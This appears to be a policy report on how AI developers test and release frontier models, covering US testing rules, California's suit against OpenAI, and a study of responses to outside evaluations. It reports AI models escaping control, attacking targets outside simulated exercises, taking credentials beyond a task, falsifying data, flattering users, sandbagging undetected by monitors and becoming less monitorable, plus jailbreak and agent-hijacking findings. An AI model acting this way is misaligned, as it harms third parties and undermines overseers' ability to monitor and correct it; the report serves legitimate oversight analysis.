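The federal government has chosen voluntary testing that covers only hacking ability. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs several agencies to design a testing scheme with developers. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence or approval.

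The government can expect at most 30 days with a model before its release. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that officials had considered requiring government approval. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser, who called the shorter period "a game changer" because developers could take part without delaying a release. Sacks had been told that the order meant calendar days. Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the government's maximum is about the same as the minimum evaluators often ask for. Sacks also expected the scheme to cover only models with a real jump in hacking ability, not every new version.

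*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agencies finished the framework by its August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that it was still unpublished on 10 September. It makes sense to keep the tests secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them and attackers could learn from them, but those reasons don't apply to a list of which models the government tested and for how long. Without such a list, outsiders can't tell whether a company took part.

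Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but says it sets up a substantial system for reviewing models before release. A later government could make that system compulsory faster than it could build a new one, though it would need new legal authority.

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the government institute now called US CAISI access to major new models before and after release. UK AISI also tests models with their developers' cooperation. The institutes can report a danger to the company and to their own governments, but they cannot block a model's release.

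The White House Accord of 29 September is broader and weaker. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes it as nonbinding. A company that ignored it would not risk a fine, but would risk embarrassment and perhaps the government's displeasure.

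The table compares the main instruments.

| Instrument | Before release | Outside check | If the developer does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Assess the model and send a model report to the AI Office | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Fines; the Commission can restrict or recall the model |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a transparency report by the time of release | None required, but the developer must disclose any | Up to $1 million per violation |
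| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Publish a framework and safety information similar to California's | None required before release | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| US hacking tests | Offer access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Classified government tests | No penalty |
| Agreements with US CAISI and UK AISI | Give the institute access | The institute's own tests | No fine; the institute loses access |
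| White House Accord | No approval step tied to a launch | An external auditor | No legal penalty |

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. The state claims that OpenAI violated its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair or misleading business practices, and created a public nuisance. Neither claim is brought under SB 53. That law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns death, injury or catastrophic harm, and a break-in that exposed a company's data does not clearly qualify.

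The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is mainly about testing. The state alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it sells but deliberately leaves them off during experiments. According to the state, OpenAI assured the public that it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight, yet in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The state also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies.

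The complaint also cites OpenAI's admission that its agents had slipped out of its control more than 80 times in tests. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state says it can't establish the full extent of the problem because OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

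OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, says in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, and that OpenAI has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. He also says the company has worked constructively with the attorney general and will continue to.

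OpenAI has a point about the rest of the industry, since Anthropic and Meta have also said their systems broke into places they shouldn't have. This might persuade a judge that such escapes are hard to prevent. It is a weaker answer to the claim that OpenAI misled people, because that claim depends on what the company said about its oversight. OpenAI has admitted that its monitors did not cover every run in which a model used tools. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

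The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and an order to change OpenAI's practices. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted misleading statements to individual customers.

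The order could matter more than the money because a judge might, for example, forbid OpenAI to run hacking tests without live monitoring. That would turn one of the company's voluntary safeguards into a legal duty that applies long before release. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, says that OpenAI already has a binding 2025 agreement with California that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. The attorney general can insist that this review takes place, but the committee decides whether the model is safe enough.

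## Release decisions followed from first test to outcome

Developers made each release decision described here, with varying amounts of outside evidence. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days. A year later Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with restrictions in September 2026 and shelved the next version later that month.

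### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and OpenAI regularly adjusted its personality and helpfulness. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model in training for answers users had given a thumbs-up. People often like to be agreed with, so this pushed the model towards flattery. OpenAI later thought the update had also weakened the reward signal that had kept flattery in check.

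OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who try out each new version before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried more about tone and style than about flattery, and OpenAI had no launch test for flattery that could have shown whether their unease was justified.

OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers and began releasing the update on 24 April. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

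The training and the user trial both depended on whether people liked an answer, so the trial was a less independent check than it seemed and was unlikely to detect a model that had learned to please people. The expert testers judged the update by a different standard, and OpenAI gave their judgement too little weight.

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI wrote that the release had been the wrong decision. It promised to let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even if they were hard to measure and the user trials looked good. It also planned to test for flattery, do more hands-on testing, and run an early trial for users who volunteered to give feedback.

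A flattery test would probably catch a repeat of this failure, but the promise about behaviour is more useful because the next problem may also be one that nobody has a test for. The promise works only if a manager is willing to delay a launch because a few testers feel uneasy.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. The model was so much better at hacking than its predecessors that Anthropic limited access to selected organisations, which could use it to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. The policy's main thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research, so a jump in hacking ability did not by itself oblige the company to restrict access.

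Outside testing supported Anthropic's view that the model was unusually capable. UK AISI found continued improvement in capture-the-flag exercises and significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. No rule determined what to do about these findings, so Anthropic's leaders had to decide.

Anthropic could act on a danger that its policy did not cover, which a company that only follows its written rules might have ignored. But a voluntary decision is easy to reverse. If a competitor had released an equally capable model the next day, nothing in the policy would have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos Preview too.

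OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later in April. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI found the model to be among the strongest it had tested, and the second to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish. The institute concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. Anthropic's restriction could therefore give defenders a head start, but probably of only weeks or months.

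In June, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos to the public. Dianne Penn, one of its heads of product management, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. The main thing Anthropic gained by waiting may be the two months it had to build safeguards.

### How OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical

OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model, and would recommend security controls to outside testers for the riskier work. Axios reported that OpenAI also told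 the White House it planned to delay the release.

OpenAI then tested whether Astra met the threshold. One of the tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in a browser component. It measures how far a model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. A model gets five attempts per flaw and full credit if any succeeds completely. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried.

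The benchmark was saturated. The flaws it used were also all public already, so Astra might have learned about them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used another published flaw that it recalled. The attack worked, but the test was supposed to measure whether Astra could develop an attack from the material provided.

OpenAI built a replacement test from 20 serious software flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less text. While working on these tasks, it also found and exploited two previously unreported flaws, which OpenAI said it was disclosing to the software's maintainers.

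Those two discoveries were closer to the Critical definition than the benchmark score was. The definition concerns unknown flaws in well-protected systems, and the benchmark used published flaws, so it could not test for this directly. OpenAI therefore had its own experts set Astra to work on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. The experts could supervise the model for safety and check its results but were not allowed to give it ideas or steer its research.

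Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts noticed that this copy lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. Without the experts' check, part of the case for a Critical rating would have depended on an easier target than OpenAI had intended. Astra also gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

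The outside evidence was less clear. Irregular, a security firm, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. The challenges have no planted flaws and no set route to success, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest.

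Both results can be right because OpenAI and Irregular chose different targets and test conditions. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular kept its tests off the public internet. A successful attack is also stronger evidence that a model has an ability than a failed attack is that it lacks one. However, the Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's published examples are one browser and one operating system. Irregular's results suggest that Astra may have been near the bottom of the Critical range.

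OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, which was the cautious choice.

OpenAI rated Astra High for biological and chemical risks. The model exceeded OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of four tests, although OpenAI thought two of those might be saturated, and it stayed below the Critical thresholds on four harder tests. OpenAI also retired an older biology test after finding a leak in it. The model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target without being told how many did, but a label in the test files showed that only one did, and some earlier checkpoints had detected this.

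Astra did not reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement. For instance, it scored 78% on 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, a clear improvement on Sol but below the indicative threshold.

Sandbagging could make such low scores misleading. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert underperformance. Because Astra was following instructions, the result does not show that it would underperform by choice. But the result does make findings that a capability is below a threshold less certain than the Critical rating for hacking, which depends on successes.

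### Safeguard and behaviour tests on Astra

The figure OpenAI publicised most was the refusal rate on a set of hacking requests written to get past a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of them and Sol refused 59%. The 95% confidence intervals are about 88% to 94% for Astra and 54% to 64% for Sol, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The comparison is still biased in Astra's favor, because the prompts came from attacking programs instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI expected those models to do badly. To make the test fairer, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in Astra's training. The result is good evidence that Astra resists attacks that worked on Sol, but not of how it will do against attacks designed for Astra.

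Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that Astra still complied with 8.5% of the requests. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made five would have about a 36% chance of at least one success. OpenAI ran this test without the finished product's filters, so the real chance should be lower.

Red teams then attacked the model with its filters in place. Four private firms found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria, but OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks. OpenAI added protections against them before launch. Its internal testers could read the model's reasoning and the filters' rules, while the firms could see only which safeguard had blocked them, so the firms' failure to find a serious jailbreak is weaker evidence that the safeguards work than it seems.

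SecureBio also found a clear improvement in the biological safeguards. The protected version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. But it answered fewer of the harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99% for Sol.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat what the company's agents had done to Hugging Face. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark involved in that incident, and planted a second copy of the answer in a honeypot, a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. A model that could not solve its assigned problem could still get the answer by breaking into the honeypot. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attacked the honeypot in about 56% of runs. Astra never attacked it, and solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

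Other tests gave Astra more chances to fail, and it took some of them:

- **Warnings.** When a model met a barrier such as an "access denied" message, it was supposed to stop. Astra looked for a way round in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.
- **Real work.** OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' past sessions. Its monitor flagged seriously unwanted behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one case the user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

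Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol, though it received fewer flags overall. The security firm accepts that Astra behaved better in the tested settings, but it does not accept that Astra will reliably respect its limits elsewhere.

Evaluation awareness explains little of the improvement in the replayed tasks. Astra's reasoning referred to a possible test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model's reasoning did this, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

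A change in Astra's reasoning is harder to discount. OpenAI judged behaviour in the replayed tasks partly by reading the models' reasoning, and Astra's is shorter and reveals less. Some of the fall in flags could therefore have occurred because the monitor detected less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch, lists this loss of monitorability among the seven most important points about Astra's safety. OpenAI released Astra because it considered the model better aligned than Sol, but much of the evidence for that came from the kind of monitoring that had become less reliable.

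Monitors that could also see Astra's actions did much better. When OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage its systems, a sensitive monitor with the full record caught the sabotage almost every time. But the monitoring system OpenAI uses sometimes failed to give the sabotage the top priority needed to page the security team.

### What outsiders had reported by launch day

UK AISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular tested Astra before its release on 3 September, and OpenAI summarised their findings in the system card it published that day. UK AISI reported the most worrying finding.

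The institute put Astra in very difficult simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra could not reach any real network. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), it attacked targets outside the exercise. In some cases it tried to slip malicious code into open-source software that other people would use, and invented false identities to win the developers' trust.

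Astra usually recognised that the limits of the exercise mattered. In a subset of runs selected as likely to produce this behaviour, it considered those limits every time but often exceeded them anyway. It requested the user's permission in 81% of runs, but in 27% it continued after receiving only automated replies. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, attacks fell to 2 in 500. Clear instructions therefore help a great deal, but users often give agents vague ones.

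Astra often suspected that the exercise was a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. The finding is much less alarming if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real. UK AISI had not determined whether this was the case by launch, but it noted that in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before attacking real targets. AISI had reason to take this seriously, since it later published an analysis of an unsanctioned supply-chain attack by Claude Mythos 5 during the institute's own testing.

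OpenAI's honeypot and UK AISI's exercise tested for nearly the same behavior but produced different results. OpenAI based its test on the Hugging Face incident, with a forbidden target close to the assigned one. UK AISI drew on other incidents, in which models had attacked open-source projects. Astra's perfect score on the honeypot was therefore weak evidence of how it would behave when the opportunity to misbehave took a different form.

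Apollo had three days with Astra, and full access to its reasoning for two of them. In one exercise, Astra falsified research data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But in about half of all samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test, and Apollo warned that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Unlike with Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo gave its results and explained why readers should not rely on them.

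UK AISI also tested how well the models could solve mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning. Astra could solve problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while Sol could solve only those that take a person under four. This supported OpenAI's finding that Astra had become harder to monitor. The institute did not have time to test whether Astra could evade monitors while working as an agent, so it made no claim about that.

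Anyone who read the card on launch day could therefore learn about the simulated attacks. But two days earlier, OpenAI had published the honeypot result and the refusal rates without mentioning UK AISI's findings. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, then called Astra the world's most "aligned" model.

### The decision to release Astra and what followed

After a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. By 1 September the release was several weeks late, partly because of the pauses after the Hugging Face attack.

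OpenAI reduced the risk mainly by limiting who could use Astra's hacking skills. Forlini reports that the first testers with full access included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI says it began offering the more restricted version to a limited number of organisations on 3 September, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days.

The Daybreak Blue programme gives approved defenders a version of Astra with fewer restrictions. OpenAI reports that this version completed 92% of requests to write a sample attack that proves a flaw is real, compared with 2.4% for the standard version. The Daybreak version still completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced hacking requests. As with Claude Mythos, the remaining risk therefore depends largely on whom the company approves.

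OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring to customers. The system can pause or stop a conversation when it detects a serious problem, but it runs alongside the model, so some harm may occur before it intervenes. For certain requests from software developers, it can raise an alert but cannot stop the work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI expected false alarms, including some that would interrupt work unrelated to security.

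Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised its account of Astra's behaviour to warn that a score of zero on the honeypot did not establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use. It added that readers should weigh the results alongside evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. Customers would have benefited from these qualifications on 3 September. On 22 September OpenAI published results from an updated honeypot test, in which Sol attacked in 59.6% of runs and Astra again attacked in none.

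UK AISI published its own account on 28 September, 25 days after the launch. It added a comparison with previous OpenAI models, reporting that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulation more often than they did. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2% of runs for a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters off, and 6.3% for Sol. The 29.2% is higher than the system card's 12%, possibly because of different scenarios or a different definition of an attack. The increase does not mean that the model had become worse, since both figures describe Astra before its release.

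The comparison with Sol is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's claims. OpenAI released Astra partly because it thought the model was better aligned than Sol, and Astra did better on nearly all of OpenAI's own tests. But Astra was several times worse than Sol on UK AISI's test. This may be because Astra is more capable and so completes attacks that Sol would have abandoned or got wrong. That explanation would be consistent with OpenAI's results, but it would not make Astra safer to use. The system card gave no figure for Sol on this test, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's leaders had the comparison when they decided to release Astra.

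The day after UK AISI's post, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card for "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Agents that work for long periods without supervision are more likely to face the kind of situation UK AISI had simulated, where instructions are vague and nobody answers requests for permission.

OpenAI handled the risk of misuse carefully. It assumed the worst before it had proof, replaced a benchmark it could no longer trust, and kept the most dangerous abilities away from most customers. Its case that Astra would not misbehave on its own was weaker. Until UK AISI finished its follow-up work, a limited release to organisations with close supervision would have been easier to justify.

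### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

On 28 September, the day of UK AISI's post, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

The decision is the clearest known case of OpenAI keeping the promise it made after the GPT-4o update to let behavioural problems block a launch. It also suggests that OpenAI took authorised limits more seriously than it had with Astra, although its evidence on the two models may have differed. It is unclear whether GPT-6.1 did worse than Astra on the same tests or had to meet a stricter standard.

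Critics had already questioned whether Astra's good behaviour would last. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI presented as better alignment may be a warning sign. It also notes that GPT-6.1 already existed and that most of the training could be done within a week. A developer that can produce a new version so quickly needs tests ready to run, because designing a new test may take longer than training the model.

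OpenAI does not appear to have released GPT-6.1 since. By late November it had moved on to GPT-6.2, whose Astra version, unlike the original, had reached the High level for self-improvement. Shelving GPT-6.1 therefore did not stop OpenAI from developing more capable versions.

The table shows which layer appears to have tipped each decision.

| Decision | Evidence for release | Evidence against release | What tipped the decision | What happened next |
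|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Automated tests and a user trial | Unease among some expert testers | The user trial | OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the release started |
| Withhold Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The company's policy did not require a hold | Hacking tests by Anthropic; UK AISI's tests agreed | Anthropic's capability tests and its leaders' judgement | A safer version reached the public in June |
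| Restrict Astra's hacking abilities, September 2026 | Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets | OpenAI's experts saw Astra break into a browser and an operating system | OpenAI's internal capability assessment | Approved defenders got fuller access than other customers |
| Release Astra to the public, September 2026 | OpenAI's refusal, honeypot and replay tests | UK AISI's simulated attacks; Apollo's doubts; weaker monitorability | OpenAI's internal safeguard and behaviour tests | UK AISI reported that Astra did worse than earlier OpenAI models on its test |
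| Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Not public | Internal tests of whether it kept to authorised limits | OpenAI's internal behaviour tests | OpenAI moved on to GPT-6.2 |

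## How often developers publicly act on outside findings

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though UK AISI had reported that the model attacked targets outside a simulated exercise. To learn how developers usually respond to outside findings, Stephen Casper and three co-authors reviewed 449 evaluation reports for *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026. For 86% of the significant findings, they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented.

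### From 449 reports to 154 findings without a documented response

Government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published the reports between March 2023 and August 2026. The study narrowed their findings in steps.

| Group | Findings | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 | Distinct findings about frontier models |
| Adverse | 211 | Empirical findings about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard, judged by developers' public safety frameworks |
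| Significant | 179 | Findings that met criteria for significant risk, which the authors had set in advance |
| Without a qualifying response | 154 | Significant findings for which the company had documented no specific and proportionate response |

The first step removed more than four-fifths of the findings. For example, a finding that a model is no better than a search engine at planning an attack is not adverse.

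Developers can less easily object to being held to someone else's standard if the study defines hazards using their own frameworks. But *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* concluded that the frameworks' vague commitments make it difficult to judge whether a planned response is adequate. A company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would have scored only 54%, three times the median score. The frameworks may also leave out real problems, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update.

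The study counts a company as having responded to a finding only if it adopted a specific mitigation, documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The mitigation could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Suppose an evaluator finds a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen. A statement that the company always works to improve its safeguards would not count, and neither would a new filter announced without mentioning the finding. A post that credited the evaluator and described the filter would count, if the filter was proportionate to the danger.

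By that standard, companies responded to 25 of the 179 significant findings, or 14%. The rate combines different companies and evaluators, so it can't be used to judge any one developer.

The Belfer Center study also documented some uptake in public policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (about 19%), but only one case involved binding action. Policymakers therefore rarely forced a response from companies that had not visibly responded.

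### Silent fixes and missing reports

A company can fix a problem without telling anyone, because it may not want to advertise a weakness or may fold the fix into a larger update. Developers would have acted on more than half of the 179 findings only if they had quietly dealt with at least 65 (42%) of the 154 with no public record of action. Public records can't rule this out.

Developers also fix some problems before an outside evaluator's report is published. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that developers go through a cycle of testing and fixing a model before they decide whether to release it. If an evaluator reports a weak filter on Monday and the company repairs it by Friday, the published report may mention neither the weakness nor the repair.

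A new model can also make an old finding less relevant. When a company replaces a model that has a known jailbreak with one that resists it, customers are safer, but the company may never connect the improvement to the evaluator who found the jailbreak. Companies also had little time to act on findings from the last months of the study, since a finding from August 2026 was at most about three and a half months old when the study came out.

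A company may also have a good reason not to mitigate a finding. It might show that the evaluator made a mistake, or that the same information is easy to find elsewhere. The study's definition requires a mitigation, so a detailed public rebuttal would not meet it. This rule is sensible when a finding poses a significant risk, but when the finding is disputed, it can put a company that responds carefully in the same category as one that never responds.

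Other gaps make companies look more responsive than they are. The study could count only published findings. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a two-day exercise in October 2024 in which around 40 researchers found 139 new ways to get past the safeguards of several AI systems. One was to ask Meta's Llama, in languages such as Russian or Telugu, for information about joining terrorist groups. The exercise was part of a programme run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which never released the report. Company representatives attended, so the companies could have acted on the findings, but the public can't check whether they did.

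*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a contract's exit clause may let a developer withhold adverse findings from the public and disclose only that a review took place. Such clauses may persuade more companies to invite evaluators, but they could also make the most embarrassing findings the least likely to enter a count like this one.

A developer's documented response to a finding doesn't prove that the fix worked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI could not properly test whether the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards was effective, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that it was.

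The Belfer Center study finds limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to outside findings in a way that others can attribute and verify. The figures support this conclusion well because it is limited to what outsiders can see, but they can't show that companies ignore 86% of serious warnings.

The 86% also does not measure how often outsiders change a release, because it combines warnings received before launch with problems found afterward. A company warned a week before launch could postpone the release, but if an academic found a jailbreak a year after launch, the company could only repair, restrict or withdraw a product already in use.

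### What the American and British institutes changed in 2025

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two of the clearest cases in which a company acted on outsiders' findings. Both involved ChatGPT Agent, which can use a computer and websites on a person's behalf.

US CAISI had early access to the agent and later attacked the released version, finding two new security vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites the user had logged into.

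At first the flaws seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. OpenAI says CAISI's team believed this, whereas CyberScoop attributes the belief to OpenAI's engineers. CAISI then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

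The fix made the product safer after launch but did not change the decision to launch it. A conventional test might have missed the danger, since neither the software flaws nor the hijacking technique was enough alone, so CAISI needed people who understood both.

Starting in May 2025, UK AISI searched for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for ChatGPT Agent, released in July, and GPT-5, released in August. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week.

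OpenAI gave the institute the helpful-only models and switchable safeguards it usually asks for, as well as prototypes of the safeguards, the company's internal rules on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off its system for banning accounts.

UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to several kinds of change:

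- **Monitoring.** OpenAI used the institute's universal jailbreaks to strengthen its monitors and to measure the improvement.
- **Product settings.** OpenAI repaired configurations that had let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation.
- **Classifiers and enforcement.** OpenAI retrained some of its filters and corrected the way it enforced some policies.

By the end, finding a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags, so an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before perfecting the attack. OpenAI reports that UK AISI judged the safeguards to have become substantially stronger. This judgment and the list of fixes warrant some caution because both come from the company whose safeguards were being tested.

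The institutes' work improved OpenAI's safeguards and overlapped with two launches, so customers probably received better protection than they would have without it. OpenAI says the collaboration was not tied to any one launch, and does not mention delaying or cancelling any release because of it.

The British case also shows that a count can miss successful work. OpenAI describes the changes by type without matching each report to a fix, so outsiders cannot tell whether it resolved every report. Findings that an evaluator reports privately may never appear in an evaluation report. But OpenAI chose to publicise these two collaborations, so its response in them was probably better than its average.

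How quickly a company can respond also depends on the type of finding. Engineers can often fix a software vulnerability in a day and check that the attack no longer works. A tendency in the model itself, such as Astra's tendency to exceed its limits when nobody answers its requests for permission, may take further training to change, and the next test may not reveal whether the training worked. The ChatGPT Agent repair is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a company could respond to UK AISI's findings about Astra.

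### How companies answered two warnings in 2026

On 3 August 2026, UK AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had in some cases gone beyond the scope of a cyber evaluation. OpenAI disclosed this and promised clearer procedures for reporting and escalating incidents. It also promised to bring together national institutes, evaluators and other developers to improve how they run dangerous tests. The response is public and linked to a particular warning, but it mainly concerns how people run evaluations, so two reasonable coders could disagree about whether it counts as a specific mitigation.

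The second warning came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. In spring 2026 its staff covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, giving each either a mass-casualty scenario or an attack on the electricity grid. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators got usable information from every platform in less than 12 hours. They combined it with outside sources and their own experience to produce plans they judged largely viable.

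All four companies replied in writing, but their answers would mostly fall short of the Belfer Center definition. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that Google pointed to continuing improvements, while Anthropic and SpaceXAI said they had added protections since the tests. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on Astra, a newer model, which generally refused more often and gave safer alternatives. This is more informative than a general assurance, but GAO did not verify it, and it does not show that OpenAI changed anything because of GAO's work.

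Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots gave an attacker any advantage over ordinary internet searches. The objection is serious because a filter prevents little harm if the same facts are easy to find online. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the scope of the investigation.

Even GAO could not always tell whether a company had responded to its tests. Two companies removed parts of its investigators' chat histories, and GAO couldn't determine whether this was a safety measure or an error. GAO also did not disclose which platform produced which results, and it withheld its prompts so that nobody could copy them. These precautions make sense, but they prevent outsiders from matching a specific weakness to a company's fix.

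Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation and will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, reacted quickly and plans an early hearing on AI risks. A hearing can embarrass a company or lead to a law, but it does not by itself require a developer to fix a model.

### Duties to respond in other industries

The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that AI companies could respond more consistently if there were formal mechanisms, modelled on those sectors, for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. For a jailbreak, this could mean that an evaluator gets enough access to find it, the company has to respond and fix it, and someone else checks the fix and later tests whether it still works. ChatGPT Agent's repair went through the early steps because both sides cooperated,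 though no rule required it.

American regulators show how a duty to respond to outside findings can work. The Food and Drug Administration publishes its warning letters to drug makers, normally asks for a written reply within 15 working days, and can check the corrections at a later inspection. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finds a violation at a power plant, it can require the operator to explain the cause, the corrections made so far and when the plant will fully comply.

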